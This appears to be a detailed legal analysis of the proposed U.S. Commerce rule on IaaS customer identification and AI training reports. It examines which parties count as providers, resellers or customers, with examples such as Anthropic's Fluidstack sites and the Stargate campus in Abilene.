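Supplying electricity for the chips probably does not count as providing "other fundamental computing resources". Lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here are processing, storage and networks, which are all functions that computers perform. Someone could argue for coverage because chips cannot compute without electricity, which arguably makes power as fundamental as storage, but that reading would also make the local electric utility an IaaS provider.

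Networking is a better argument for coverage, because many landlords also sell internet connections and cables between tenants' machines, and "networks" is on the list. The usual answer is that a customer can't deploy and run software on a cable. The lab's software runs on its own servers. But Commerce did not apply this condition strictly. It counted content delivery networks and proxy services as IaaS products, although the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that customers cannot deploy software on them.

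Similarly, the coalition asked Commerce to clarify that a registrar does not become an IaaS provider by bundling name resolution, which Commerce treats as a covered service, with the sale of a domain name. A landlord that includes an internet connection in the rent would want the same assurance.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for communications and technology companies, argued that by covering services that carry content, Commerce would be regulating the transmission of information, which Congress placed outside the President's powers under IEEPA. This is a reason to read "networks" narrowly, and a court that took it seriously would be reluctant to extend the rule to firms that merely connect a customer's own machines. The better reading is that ordinary connectivity does not make a landlord an IaaS provider, though this is less certain than the answer for space and power.

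The rule's purpose is also an argument for covering landlords. If they are outside the rule, a foreign lab could place its own chips in a Texas data center and train a model there without any American company having to identify it. That gap matters for a rule that is partly about AI training. It matters less for the original concern with hackers, who rely on servers they can abandon within hours. Commerce could close the gap by adding colocation to the definition, but the word "provides" is a weak basis for covering colocation by interpretation.

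### Example 4 and the owner of the building

Only Example 4 in section 7.308(b)(3), out of the Department of Commerce's four examples for the AI training report, has a separate building owner. In that example, a US company (Corporation A) trains a model for a foreign company (Corporation B). The computing infrastructure that A uses is "co-located" in a building that belongs to a third company, Corporation C. Commerce made Corporation A responsible for the report.

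This is good evidence that a landlord has no duty to report. Of the four examples, only Example 4 specifies who must report, and Corporation C is the only other company in it that could plausibly have had that duty. Commerce presumably included C to show that owning the building does not create a duty to report. The examples are also part of the proposed regulation, so they would carry more weight than the preamble.

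The evidence is not conclusive. Commerce stated that A has a duty, but it did not state that C has none, and it did not give C's nationality. The reporting duty falls on U.S. IaaS providers, so if C were a foreign company outside the United States, it would have no duty regardless of what it supplied. It seems unlikely that Commerce meant C to be foreign, since that would have been an odd fact to leave out, but the text allows that reading.

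The example leaves unclear who owns the machines. "Co-located" normally describes equipment that a tenant brings into someone else's building, which suggests that A owns the infrastructure. But A could have leased it from a finance company, or C could own both the building and the servers. If C owned the servers and kept them running for A, C would look like an ordinary cloud provider with A as its customer. Commerce did not say whether C would then also have to report.

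The example also leaves unclear whether A is a U.S. IaaS provider. Only those providers have to report, but Commerce described A simply as a U.S. person. A trains a model for B, and B may never run any software on A's machines. Under the ordinary definition, B is buying a finished model, not an IaaS product. Either Commerce assumed that A also sells computing to other customers, or it wanted the training report requirement to cover companies outside the definition.

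Example 4 therefore can't establish whether an operator or a lessor supplies an IaaS product. If a foreign lab trains its own model on its own chips in a US landlord's building, no party corresponds to Corporation A in the example, so there may be nobody to file the report.

### What hosting companies told Commerce

The companies with the most to lose from a broad reading did not emphasize colocation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which has data centers among its members, ended its comment with four requests for a narrower rule: tighter definitions of "software" and "predefined", safe harbors for identification programs, guidance on exemptions, and permission to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. None of these requests is specific to firms that house other people's machines. CCIA's comment does not mention colocation, and BSA asked that the definition exclude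 platform and software services.

The industry therefore argued with Commerce over which software services the rule covers and said little about hardware. Data center landlords may have thought the rule obviously did not apply to them. They may also not have considered the question, because in early 2024 a lab that placed its own chips in a custom-built campus was a less familiar customer than a website owner.

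The coalition mentioned ownership in a passage about who holds customer information. It read Commerce's phrase "direct providers" as presumably meaning the firms that "own and operate the facilities and equipment" for computing. As a test, this would exclude a firm that runs leased machines and a lessor that leaves the operation to others. It would also exclude a cloud company that rents its building from a developer, which nobody seems to want, so the coalition's phrase is better read as describing the usual provider.

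Commerce's estimate of the number of affected firms includes no separate allowance for data center landlords. The census category that the coalition preferred could include many colocation firms. Neither side was trying to classify landlords, so the figures are only weak evidence that Commerce thought the rule would leave them out.

### An operator that runs machines the lab owns

The hardest case is a full operating contract, where the lab owns the servers but another firm does all the work of running them. The lab's engineers may never enter the building, and they use the cluster just as they would one rented from a cloud company.

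There is a reasonable argument that the operator supplies an IaaS product. The definition includes "managed" services, and the operator configures and maintains the chips. The operator could also be said to provide the processing, because the chips can't do useful processing until someone makes them work together. It also has the login records that the identification rules require. And if the lab has handed over day-to-day control, the arrangement comes close to the preamble's description of a customer that does not control the hardware and pays a third party for access to it.

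The argument against coverage also starts with the word "access". A lab does not normally buy access to its own chips; it hires a firm to look after them. The "managed" clause adds little to the case for coverage, since it describes one kind of IaaS product, and a service must first meet the basic conditions for being one. Maintenance is not a computing resource. If it were, every contractor that looks after a hospital's or a bank's server room would be an IaaS provider, and Commerce did not mention this large group of firms.

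Commerce's description of costs also supports the operator's position. It described customers who avoid the direct cost of maintaining servers, but this lab pays for maintenance under a separate contract and pays for replacement chips. The point is weaker if the lab pays the operator one fixed monthly fee that covers everything, including parts. The lab has then passed on most of the costs that distinguish an owner from a renter, except the fall in the chips' value.

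An operator that supplies only the labor to run lab-owned machines is probably outside the definition, but the operating contract could change that.

- **The operator supplies some of the equipment.** It might own the storage system or the network switches while the lab owns the chips. Either would be enough, since both storage and networks are on the list of computing resources.
- **The operator may substitute its own machines.** If it can meet its obligations by running the lab's jobs elsewhere in its fleet, the lab is receiving computing capacity and not just care of its property.
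- **The lab's ownership is nominal.** The operator might have to buy the chips back at a fixed price, keep any profit from reselling them and bear the loss if they fail. It would then have most of the risks and rewards of ownership without the title.

A firm that supplies only storage could easily be surprised to find itself covered. Suppose that a lab owns $5 billion of servers and the operator brings its own storage system, for which it charges $50 million. The storage arguably meets the definition of an IaaS product even though it cannot run software alone, because the lab's software runs with it and the word "storage" in the definition would otherwise have little effect. If the storage is an IaaS product, the operator would need to identify the lab and its beneficial owners as fully as if it had supplied the whole cluster. The maximum civil penalty would be lower, because it depends on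 the transaction behind the violation. Twice the value of the storage contract is $100 million, compared with $10 billion for a contract covering all the servers.

A lab and its operator can reduce the doubt by signing one contract for labor on the lab's equipment and another for any storage, networking or spare capacity that the operator supplies. The rule would still apply to the second contract, but it would be clear which relationship is the Account.

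### A finance company that leases chips to the lab

AI chips are expensive, so a lab may prefer to lease them. Typically, investors and lenders fund a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one deal. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to the lab for several years, and the rent repays the investors. Elon Musk's AI company xAI reportedly uses such a vehicle. Whether that vehicle would be supplying an IaaS product depends on the terms of the lease.

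The rule's language fits leasing better than colocation. Trump's order refers to leased servers and to lessees of IaaS products. Under the proposed rule, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a type of "lessee" from the identification duties, which would be pointless if leases were never covered. A leased server provides processing, and the lab can install whatever software it likes. On this view, a finance company that leases 50,000 chips to a lab is doing what a specialist cloud does.

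The counterargument is that a finance company supplies equipment and credit, not a working service. The definition's "unmanaged" category describes the least that Commerce expected a provider to do, which is to ensure "that the product is available to the consumer". Many finance leases do not require even this of the lessor. The lab chooses the chips, the manufacturer delivers them, and the lab insures and repairs them and must keep paying rent if they break. A lessor with no responsibility for whether the servers work does less than an unmanaged provider.

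If the lab takes delivery of the 50,000 chips, pays a hosting firm to run them and owes the full rent even if 5,000 of them fail, the lease is a way to finance equipment and is probably outside the definition. If the lessor must instead keep 98 percent of the chips running and reduce the rent when it doesn't, the same 5,000 failures would leave only 90 percent running, and the lessor would owe the lab a reduction. That lease amounts to bare-metal rental, and the definition would cover it wherever the servers are.

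A lease that falls outside the definition when the lessor is considered alone can fall within it when the lessor's affiliates are included. If the lessor and the hosting firm belong to one corporate group, together they supply working servers. The Department of Commerce's definition of an entity includes a "group" or "subgroup", so Commerce could argue that the group is a single person offering a single product. The group would reply that each company signed a separate contract, and that Commerce defined an Account by the relationship established to provide IaaS products. Commerce would have the better argument if neither contract made commercial sense without the other.

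Commerce would find it harder to rely on evasion. The definition of "transaction" includes arrangements designed to get around the rule, but it refers only to section 7.307, the provision on special measures, and the customer identification duties have no matching language. A group that split a rental into a lease and a hosting contract to avoid those duties might therefore succeed, unless Commerce could show that the two contracts amount to an IaaS product under the ordinary definition.

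### A cloud company's machines with deep control by the lab

A lab can also have a lot of control over machines that it neither owns nor leases from a finance company, because large customers can negotiate terms that ordinary customers aren't offered. The lab might choose the network layout, install its own low-level software on the chips and decide when maintenance takes place. It might even require the cloud company's technicians to have an escort in the data hall.

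For example, Anthropic uses a large cluster of Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips and, through Google's cloud, Google's AI processors, called TPUs, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership*. Suppose its contract with Amazon or Google gave Anthropic all the powers just described.

The cloud company might then argue that Anthropic is no longer a consumer of infrastructure, because most consumers don't manage the hardware and Anthropic does. On this view, the cloud company does little more than rent out chips and the space they occupy. The preamble's reference to "access" gives this argument some support, because a lab that can keep the provider's staff out of the data hall seems to possess the machines and not just have access to them.

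The argument fails because the cloud company still provides the processing. Anthropic did not have the chips before it signed the contract, and it would lose them when the contract ended. The provider pays for replacements and operating costs. The lab has unusual control for a consumer, but the word "typically" in the definition allows for that. The definition also covers bare-metal customers, who already control a machine from the operating system up.

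Control could matter if the lab also took over the cloud company's other responsibilities. If the lab's own staff did all the maintenance, and the lab bore the operating costs and the risk of failure, the cloud company would only own the chips and be owed rent. The contract would then resemble the finance lease in which the lessor has no duty to keep the chips working. The reason for leaving it outside the definition would be that the cloud company no longer provided a working service. Negotiating more technical freedom would not be enough to take a contract outside the definition.

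### Anthropic's data centers with Fluidstack

Anthropic's newer sites could fall into several of these categories. On 12 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York that are "custom built for Anthropic". Its partner is Fluidstack, an AI infrastructure company. The first sites were due to open during 2026.

These announcements do not make clear who owns the chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as the first major data center build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly, rather than through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. That description is consistent with Anthropic owning the chips, and so is Anthropic's use of the word "investment" for the money. But companies also use "investment" for long commitments to pay rent, and a lab can direct the construction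 of a building while someone else buys the servers inside it. It is also unclear which company will employ the people in the 800 permanent jobs at the sites, or whether they will work on the servers.

The result under the proposed rule depends on which of the following the contracts provide for.

| Owner of the chips | Who keeps them running | Does Anthropic receive an IaaS product? |
|---|---|---|
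| Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably not, since the outside firms supply only the site and its services |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | Probably not, unless Fluidstack also supplies storage, networking or substitute machines |
| Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Yes, even though the site serves only Anthropic |
| A finance company, leasing to Anthropic | Anthropic or its contractor | Probably not, if the lessor has no duty to keep the chips working |
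| A finance company, leasing to Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Yes, because Fluidstack supplies working servers that it has leased |

The answer may differ between sites, or between two halls at the same site. An analyst with access to the contracts should check who ordered the chips, who bears the loss if they fail, and whether the contracts promise that a certain share of them will be running. Without the contracts, lenders' filings can help. A lender that takes equipment as security usually registers its claim with a state office. The registration identifies the borrower and describes the collateral, but it would not show who operates the machines.

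Even if Fluidstack supplies an IaaS product, the identification duties might not apply to it, because they fall on United States persons and Bloomberg described the company as UK-based. Whether they apply would depend on which Fluidstack company signed the contract with Anthropic and where that company was organized or located.

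## Who counts as provider, customer and reseller in a chain of contracts

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would be the U.S. IaaS provider under the proposed rule and OpenAI would be its customer. Crusoe, which built the campus, would have no duties there because it supplies a building, not computing. A company's role depends on what it supplies under each contract, so a company that is only a landlord under one contract can be a provider under another.

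Most chains of contracts are as easy to classify as the one at Abilene. The doubtful ones mainly involve foreign companies with machines in the United States and American companies that resell foreign capacity.

### How the definitions depend on one another

The proposed rule defines each role in terms of an IaaS product. A U.S. IaaS provider offers the product, an Account is the business relationship for supplying it, and the customer is whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain that Account. A contract that does not supply an IaaS product therefore creates no Account, and neither party is a provider or a customer under it.

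A Reseller Account is an Account set up to supply products to someone who will then offer them, in whole or in part, to a third party. A reseller is a person, American or foreign, that maintains a Reseller Account. A reseller therefore always has both a supplier of computing and a customer of its own.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, an American reseller would count as a U.S. IaaS provider and have the same duties as its supplier, although the two could agree that the reseller will use the supplier's customer identification program. The rule would make American suppliers responsible for their foreign resellers rather than regulate those resellers directly, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* explains. The supplier would have to certify each foreign reseller's program to Commerce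 every year and provide a copy within ten days of a request.

The identification duties fall on "each U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products". The provider must be a United States person, and the product must be owned by a United States person or operated within the United States. A Dutch company's cluster in Texas meets the product requirement because of its location, but the company may not qualify as a United States person.

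In practice, the provider test excludes far more arrangements than the product test. Machines pass the product test if they are in the United States or belong to the American company offering them. An American company's product might fail only if it is foreign-owned capacity running abroad.

The duty to report AI training falls on "each U.S. IaaS provider", a phrase that doesn't mention products. Commerce introduced it in the preamble as an abbreviation of the longer phrase that does, so both tests probably apply to the reporting duty too.

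The two tests are easy to confuse. In *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that an organization counts as US-based if a US person owns it or it operates within the United States, but that is the test for products. Applied to providers, it would cover an American cloud company's Norwegian subsidiary, which Commerce said it did not intend to cover. It would also clearly cover the Dutch company in Texas, whose position under the actual definition is uncertain.

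### The Abilene campus, contract by contract

Abilene is the first of several sites planned under Stargate, a program to build data centers for OpenAI. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, estimates that by 1 November 2026 the campus had computing equipment equivalent to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips. The equipment uses 824 megawatts and cost about $31.2 billion. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two would be working by November, but Oracle had given no date for them.

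The first contract is between Crusoe and Oracle. According to *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, a note from the private-company research firm Sacra, Crusoe would build and co-own the site with financing from Blue Owl and JPMorgan, then lease it to Oracle. CRN Asia's *Oracle Q1 earnings* reported that Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that Oracle owns the equipment inside its buildings but not the buildings themselves. Crusoe (2025) announced that Oracle began delivering the server racks in June 2025.

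Crusoe therefore supplies a building with power and cooling, while Oracle brings the processing, storage and networks. Like other landlords, Crusoe supplies no IaaS product under this lease, so under the rule it is not a provider and Oracle is not its customer. Crusoe's lenders supply money and have no role under the rule.

Published accounts disagree about who operates the site. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe as the developer and operator, whereas Sacra expected Oracle to operate it. They may be describing different jobs, since Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. Most likely, Crusoe runs the power and cooling and Oracle runs the servers. Even if Crusoe's staff also replaced failed servers, Crusoe probably would not be a provider, because the servers belong to Oracle.

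The contract that matters for the rule is the second one, between Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle (2025) described the campus in a fact sheet as running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its cloud service, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* also reports that the company had begun training and inference on the capacity. OpenAI is therefore receiving an IaaS product, because it gets processing on which it runs its own software. The product qualifies as a U.S. product on two separate grounds, since an American company owns the chips and they are in Texas. Oracle is the U.S. IaaS provider, the contract creates the Account, and OpenAI is the customer.

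Oracle would also struggle to argue that it does not "offer" this cluster. The network connecting the Abilene chips is part of OCI Zettascale10, a cluster product that Oracle announced as part of its cloud service. In *From the Q4 earnings call*, published after its June 2026 results, Oracle described its infrastructure as fundamentally multi-tenant and said it continually moves capacity between customers.

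These accounts establish the main roles but not the detailed contract terms, such as who pays for repairs. Those terms are worth checking because Oracle also lets customers bring their own hardware, and by June 2026 it had signed $75 billion of contracts in which customers either did that or paid in advance. Paying in advance does not change who supplies the computing. But if OpenAI owned the chips in one of the buildings, an analyst would have to classify those chips as lab-held and check what else Oracle supplied.

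Who Oracle's customer is also needs checking. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* reported that the Abilene contract was believed to have passed to Stargate. If Stargate is only the name of a program, OpenAI is the customer. If a separate Stargate company signed with Oracle and passed the computing on to OpenAI, that company would be Oracle's customer and a reseller, and OpenAI would be the reseller's customer. Oracle described a July 2025 agreement for further capacity as between itself and OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI is the customer, but that agreement did not cover the first buildings.

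Selling ChatGPT to the public does not make OpenAI a reseller of an IaaS product. ChatGPT's users depend on Oracle's servers, but they use a program that OpenAI wrote and cannot install their own software on the machines. OpenAI would become a reseller if it let outside developers rent the servers and run any software they chose.

The analysis has to go contract by contract because a company can be a provider to some customers and not to others. Besides the Oracle campus in Abilene, Crusoe has a separate 900-megawatt campus there for Microsoft and sells computing through its own service, Crusoe Cloud, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity*. Crusoe is a U.S. IaaS provider to anyone who rents servers from Crusoe Cloud, so it would need a customer identification program for them, but that would not turn its lease with Oracle into an Account.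 Whether the rule would cover the Microsoft campus depends, as it does for Oracle's, on whether the tenant or Crusoe supplies the servers.

### When one cloud company rents from another

The original plan for Abilene had an extra company in the chain. Crusoe would lease the site to Oracle, and Oracle would lease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics.

If Oracle had supplied Microsoft with working servers, Oracle would have been the provider and Microsoft its customer. As an American reseller, Microsoft would also have been a provider, with OpenAI as its customer. Oracle would have had to find out whether Microsoft and its beneficial owners were United States persons, and Microsoft would have had to do the same for OpenAI. OpenAI would not have been Oracle's customer, because the two would have had no contract for an Account.

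The word "lease" could also mean that Oracle leased only the building to Microsoft, which installed its own chips. In that case, Oracle would have been a second landlord and Microsoft the only provider.

The duties work differently when the company in the middle is foreign. Suppose an American cloud company rents 20,000 chips to a French company, which rents them all to a Japanese lab. The French company is a foreign reseller. It would have to identify the lab, but only because the rule would require the American company to make this a condition of supplying the chips.

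The 30-day deadline for dropping a reseller that has not fixed its program is a particular risk for a single-customer cluster. A reseller with thousands of small customers could move many of them to another supplier. The Japanese lab would have to find 20,000 chips elsewhere, possibly in the middle of a training run, even though it had done nothing wrong. Commerce asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of ending reseller relationships. The lab would want a right to contract directly with the American company if the reseller dropped out.

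The rule is less clear if the chain contains two foreign companies. Suppose the French company rents the chips to a Singaporean company, which then supplies the lab. The regulatory definition requires a foreign reseller to have an Account but does not say the Account must be with a U.S. provider, so the Singaporean company fits it. In the preamble, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a foreign reseller as having an account with a U.S. IaaS provider, and the Singaporean company has no such account.

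Under the preamble's version, the French company would have to identify the Singaporean company, but perhaps nobody would have to identify the lab. The 2021 order's reference to sub-lessees supports extending the identification duty to the end of the chain. The practical objection is that the American company has no contract with the Singaporean company and can influence it only through the French one. An American provider could address this by forbidding further resale unless the next company in the chain accepts the same duties.

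### When a lab lets out spare capacity

An AI lab can become a provider without intending to enter the cloud business. This could happen if an American lab with 50,000 chips finished a training run and let a startup use 5,000 of them for three months.

If the lab owns the chips, it is now a U.S. IaaS provider, because it is a United States person offering an IaaS product. The definition sets no minimum capacity, and Commerce rejected a general exemption for small firms because hackers could use them to attack larger networks. Before giving any foreign customer an Account, the lab would have to set up a customer identification program and submit a certification form to Commerce. That is a lot of work for a three-month deal, so the lab might prefer to leave the chips idle or offer them only to American companies. If it offered them to American companies, it would still have to check that the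 customer and its beneficial owners were American.

If the American lab rents the chips from a cloud company, it is still a provider to the startup, but it might not be a "reseller". A Reseller Account is one set up to supply a person who "will then offer" the products to others, and when this lab signed its contract, it planned to use all the chips itself. This matters because only a firm that is purely a reseller may adopt its supplier's identification program, so the lab might have to write its own.

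The distinction matters more if the lab is foreign, because a foreign lab is generally not a U.S. IaaS provider. If it opened its Account for its own use, and so isn't a foreign reseller either, the rule might not require anyone to identify the startup. If the lab and the cloud company amended their contract to allow subletting, Commerce could reasonably argue that they set up a new Account for resale when they did so. That argument is weaker if the original contract already allowed subletting and the lab used the clause later.

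Commerce probably did not intend this gap. In the preamble, it wrote that a provider need not verify an American customer unless someone adds a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resells all or part of the Account to a foreign person. The regulatory text omits the exception for resale. It exempts an Account from the other requirements once the provider has verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. To be safe, a cloud company could require its customers to ask permission before reselling.

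### Foreign companies with machines in the United States

The New Jersey site that the Dutch cloud company Nebius runs for Microsoft may be a real example of a foreign company running its own machines in the United States, but it is unconfirmed who owns the machines and which Nebius company signed the contract. The reasoning is easier to follow with an invented example, in which a Dutch cloud company owns 30,000 chips in a New Jersey data center and rents them all to one customer.

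The cluster is a U.S. IaaS product because it operates within the United States. If the Dutch company's American subsidiary signs the contract with the customer, the subsidiary is a U.S. IaaS provider because it is a United States person, even though its parent is Dutch and owns the chips.

The case is difficult when the Dutch parent signs the contract itself. The parent is not organized under American law, so it is a United States person only if it counts as a "person located in the United States". Commerce did not define "located", but "person" includes entities, so the phrase can cover a company. A company with a data center, staff and customers in New Jersey is located there in an ordinary sense, even if its head office is in Amsterdam. This reading also fits the rule's purpose, because hackers and AI labs could use the Dutch company's New Jersey servers just as they could use an American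 company's.

The best argument against treating the whole Dutch company as a United States person because of its one data center in New Jersey is that its clusters in Finland and France would become U.S. IaaS products, since a United States person would own them. Its customers there would then face American identity checks. Commerce also wrote a specific test for entities, organization under American law, and added that foreign branches of American entities count. It did not add that American branches of foreign entities count, though that was the obvious place to say so.

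A middle reading, which treats only the New Jersey operation as a US entity, avoids most of these problems. Commerce's definition of an entity includes a "subgroup" and any "other organization", so it could cover that operation separately from the rest of the company, which would remain foreign. The New Jersey operation would then have to identify its customers, and the Finnish and French clusters would be unaffected. This is probably the most sensible reading, but a court might not accept that a branch which cannot sign a contract in its own name is a separate person. Commerce could settle this by stating whether an American branch counts.

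The answer matters much less if the customer is an American cloud company that uses the cluster to serve labs. That company is an American reseller of a product operated in the United States, so it is a U.S. IaaS provider and must identify its own foreign customers. If Microsoft rented servers from Nebius and resold the computing to a lab, Microsoft would have to check the lab regardless of Nebius's status, which would affect only whether Nebius had to check Microsoft.

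### Machines abroad and foreign subsidiaries

An American company that runs a cluster in Norway in its own name has the same identification duties as it would in Texas, because the definition of a United States person includes the foreign branches of American companies.

A Norwegian subsidiary is different because it is a separate company organized under Norwegian law. Several commenters on the 2021 notice argued that the order did not extend to foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, writing in the preamble that a foreign subsidiary of a U.S. IaaS provider is not itself a U.S. IaaS provider. If the Norwegian subsidiary owns the machines and contracts with the lab, the identification duties do not apply.

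The exclusion may not help when a foreign subsidiary sells capacity on machines that its American parent owns. The subsidiary would need an arrangement with the parent to use them, and a written agreement with records of usage could be an Account. In that case, the subsidiary would be a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to ensure that the subsidiary identified its customers. The exclusion might therefore give many cloud companies little relief if their foreign subsidiaries mainly sell the parent's service.

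Second, the American parent might sign the customer's contract while the subsidiary owns the machines. The parent would be a U.S. IaaS provider, but it is less clear that the product would be American. The definition refers to a product "owned by any United States person", which could mean the service the parent sells or the hardware its subsidiary owns. The duties apply if the product is the service, which is the better reading because the definition covers products and services and doesn't mention title to the machines.

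Third, the preamble's exclusion can conflict with the definition of a United States person. Suppose an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary runs servers in Texas. Under the preamble, the subsidiary is not a provider, but under the definition it may be a person located in the United States. If so, the regulatory text should prevail. The commenters' reasoning also does not fit this case well, since they distinguished U.S. IaaS products from those that foreign subsidiaries offer, and a cluster in Texas is a U.S. IaaS product by definition.

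It is unclear whether the proposed rule covers an American company that resells computing from foreign-owned machines abroad. Suppose an American company rents a Finnish company's cluster in Finland and resells the computing to a lab. The American company is a U.S. IaaS provider, but the cluster is neither American-owned nor in the United States. However, Commerce wrote in the preamble that it considers Reseller Accounts to be IaaS products. If the American company owns its Reseller Account, it owns an IaaS product, and the duties would apply.

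That statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule, which defines an Account as a relationship for providing products, not as a product itself. Commerce may have meant only that computing remains an IaaS product when someone resells it. An American reseller could reasonably argue that it has no duties here, but relying on that argument would be risky.

The table assumes that the lab is receiving an IaaS product and that it, or one of its beneficial owners, is foreign.

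| Owner of the machines | Location | Who contracts with the lab | U.S. IaaS product? | Is that company a U.S. IaaS provider? | Do the identification duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | United States | The owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US company | Abroad | The owner, directly or through a foreign branch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US company | Anywhere | A foreign reseller, including a subsidiary that resells | Yes | Usually not | Yes, through the US supplier |
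| US company's foreign subsidiary | Abroad | The subsidiary | Doubtful | No | No |
| US company's foreign subsidiary | Abroad | The US parent | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Foreign company | United States | Its US subsidiary or a US reseller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company | United States | The foreign company itself | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Foreign company | Abroad | A US reseller | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
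| Foreign company | Abroad | The foreign company itself | No | No | No |

### Why a foreign cloud company with its own chips is not a foreign reseller

A "foreign reseller" must have an Account for IaaS products. A foreign company is therefore not a foreign reseller merely because it buys chips from an American supplier and sells the use of them to others, though it is often mistakenly called one. If it buys the chips outright, it receives goods, which it combines with its own building, power and staff to produce a new service.

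Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 Nvidia chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a lab. The company is not a foreign reseller, since nobody provides it with an IaaS product. It isn't a U.S. IaaS provider either, and its cluster is not a U.S. IaaS product. Selling the chips does not make Nvidia responsible for the company's customers. Export controls may still apply to the sale, and they matter more for overseas clusters that serve Chinese companies.

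If the Malaysian company instead rented the same 10,000 chips from an American cloud company to rent them on to the lab, it would be a foreign reseller. The American company would then have to ensure that the Malaysian company identified the lab. The chips could be in the same building in both cases, and the lab might not notice a difference.

A company can also rent out its own chips while reselling access to someone else's. If the Malaysian company owns 8,000 chips and rents 2,000 from an American cloud company for resale, it is a foreign reseller only for the 2,000. Its American supplier is responsible for checks on customers who use those chips, not on customers who use only the other 8,000. This separation would be hard to maintain if software moved the lab's jobs freely between the two groups. The American supplier would then have good reason to insist that the Malaysian company identify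 every customer whose jobs could run on the rented chips.

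## Whether the customer or its owners are foreign

Even if a cluster is an IaaS product, the proposed rule does not apply to the Account if the lab and all its beneficial owners are United States persons, however large the cluster is. The provider still has to find out whether they are, which can be difficult if the lab has several layers of investors, because Commerce did not explain how to count shares held through other companies or what it means to control a customer.

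### The exclusion for American customers

Proposed section 7.302 contains two versions of the exclusion. Paragraph (d)(1)(i) excludes an Account opened for use by a US person from the rule if the provider "determines" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. Paragraph (d)(2)(iv) exempts the Account from all other requirements if the provider "verifies" the same facts using the methods in its customer identification program.

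A provider could determine a lab's status from a certificate of incorporation, a list of shareholders and a signed statement. Verifying that status might also require independent evidence of who each owner is. The difference may be small in practice, because a provider relying on paragraph (d)(1)(i) must also use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claims to be a US person. A provider with a billion-dollar contract at stake would be wise to verify.

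Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person regardless of citizenship, so a French citizen living in San Francisco qualifies. An American citizen living in Paris also qualifies.

The exclusion applies to the Account rather than the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security would require "each" U.S. IaaS provider to maintain a written program, which seems to include a firm whose only customer is an American lab. Two provisions suggest otherwise. A newly established provider would have to certify its program before giving an Account to a foreign customer, so arguably it can wait until it is about to take on such a customer. Providers would also have to tell Commerce about a change in their business that makes the program unnecessary, which implies that some providers don't need one. Neither provision clearly exempts a provider with only American customers, so the safer course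 is to write a short program and certify it every year.

### What the provider has to collect from American customers

The regulatory text and the preamble differ on how much data providers must collect from US customers. The text requires the full list of data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the provider decides what information it needs to tell whether they are US persons. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that a program would include the minimum data collection for "all prospective customers", with only verification limited to foreign ones. It also asked whether providers should have to delete data on Accounts that belong exclusively to US persons, which suggests that it expected them to hold such data.

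Law firms disagree about which customers the proposal covers. Crowell & Moring told clients that the minimum data collection applies to each customer. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* took the program requirements to apply only to foreign account holders, but warned that they might reach further in practice. An article in the National Law Review took the middle position that providers seem to have to treat every customer as foreign until they have collected and assessed the information. Steptoe's reading is better because it follows the regulatory text.

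For a single-customer cluster, the choice between these readings mainly affects the access logs. A provider will already have the lab's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number from the contract. The remaining item is the IP address, date and time of each login or administrative action. Hundreds of engineers and automated programs may use a large cluster, so this record would be very long. Commerce listed the record among the information to obtain before opening an Account, when nobody has logged in yet, so Commerce presumably meant the provider to keep collecting it afterwards.

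Critics objected to any check on Americans. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents or other information from American users to confirm their status. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce cannot use IEEPA to regulate dealings between an American provider and an American customer, because IEEPA covers transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

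Commerce could reply that providers can't identify foreign customers without asking everyone where they are from. A court would probably accept a brief inquiry more readily than full data collection from Americans, and this is another reason to prefer the narrower regulatory text. The privacy objection is weaker for an AI lab than for a person renting a small server, although a lab may consider its list of shareholders a trade secret.

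### Counting ownership

Only an individual can be a beneficial owner. Suppose a shareholder who lives abroad and is not a US citizen directly owns 27 percent of an American lab. She is a foreign beneficial owner, so the exclusion does not apply. If she owned 24 percent, she would fall below the ownership threshold, but she would still be a beneficial owner if she exercised substantial control.

A foreign fund that owns 40 percent of the lab can't be a beneficial owner because it is an entity, so the provider has to look for individuals who own or control it. If the fund has 200 equal investors, each indirectly owns 0.2 percent of the lab. But if one manager decides how to vote the fund's shares, she arguably controls 40 percent of the lab and is a beneficial owner.

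If a committee of five makes those decisions by majority vote, no individual controls the shares alone. The lab could then be 40 percent foreign-owned and still qualify as a wholly American customer, provided no foreign individual has substantial control in some other way. This is strange for a rule about foreign persons, but it follows because the definition covers only individuals.

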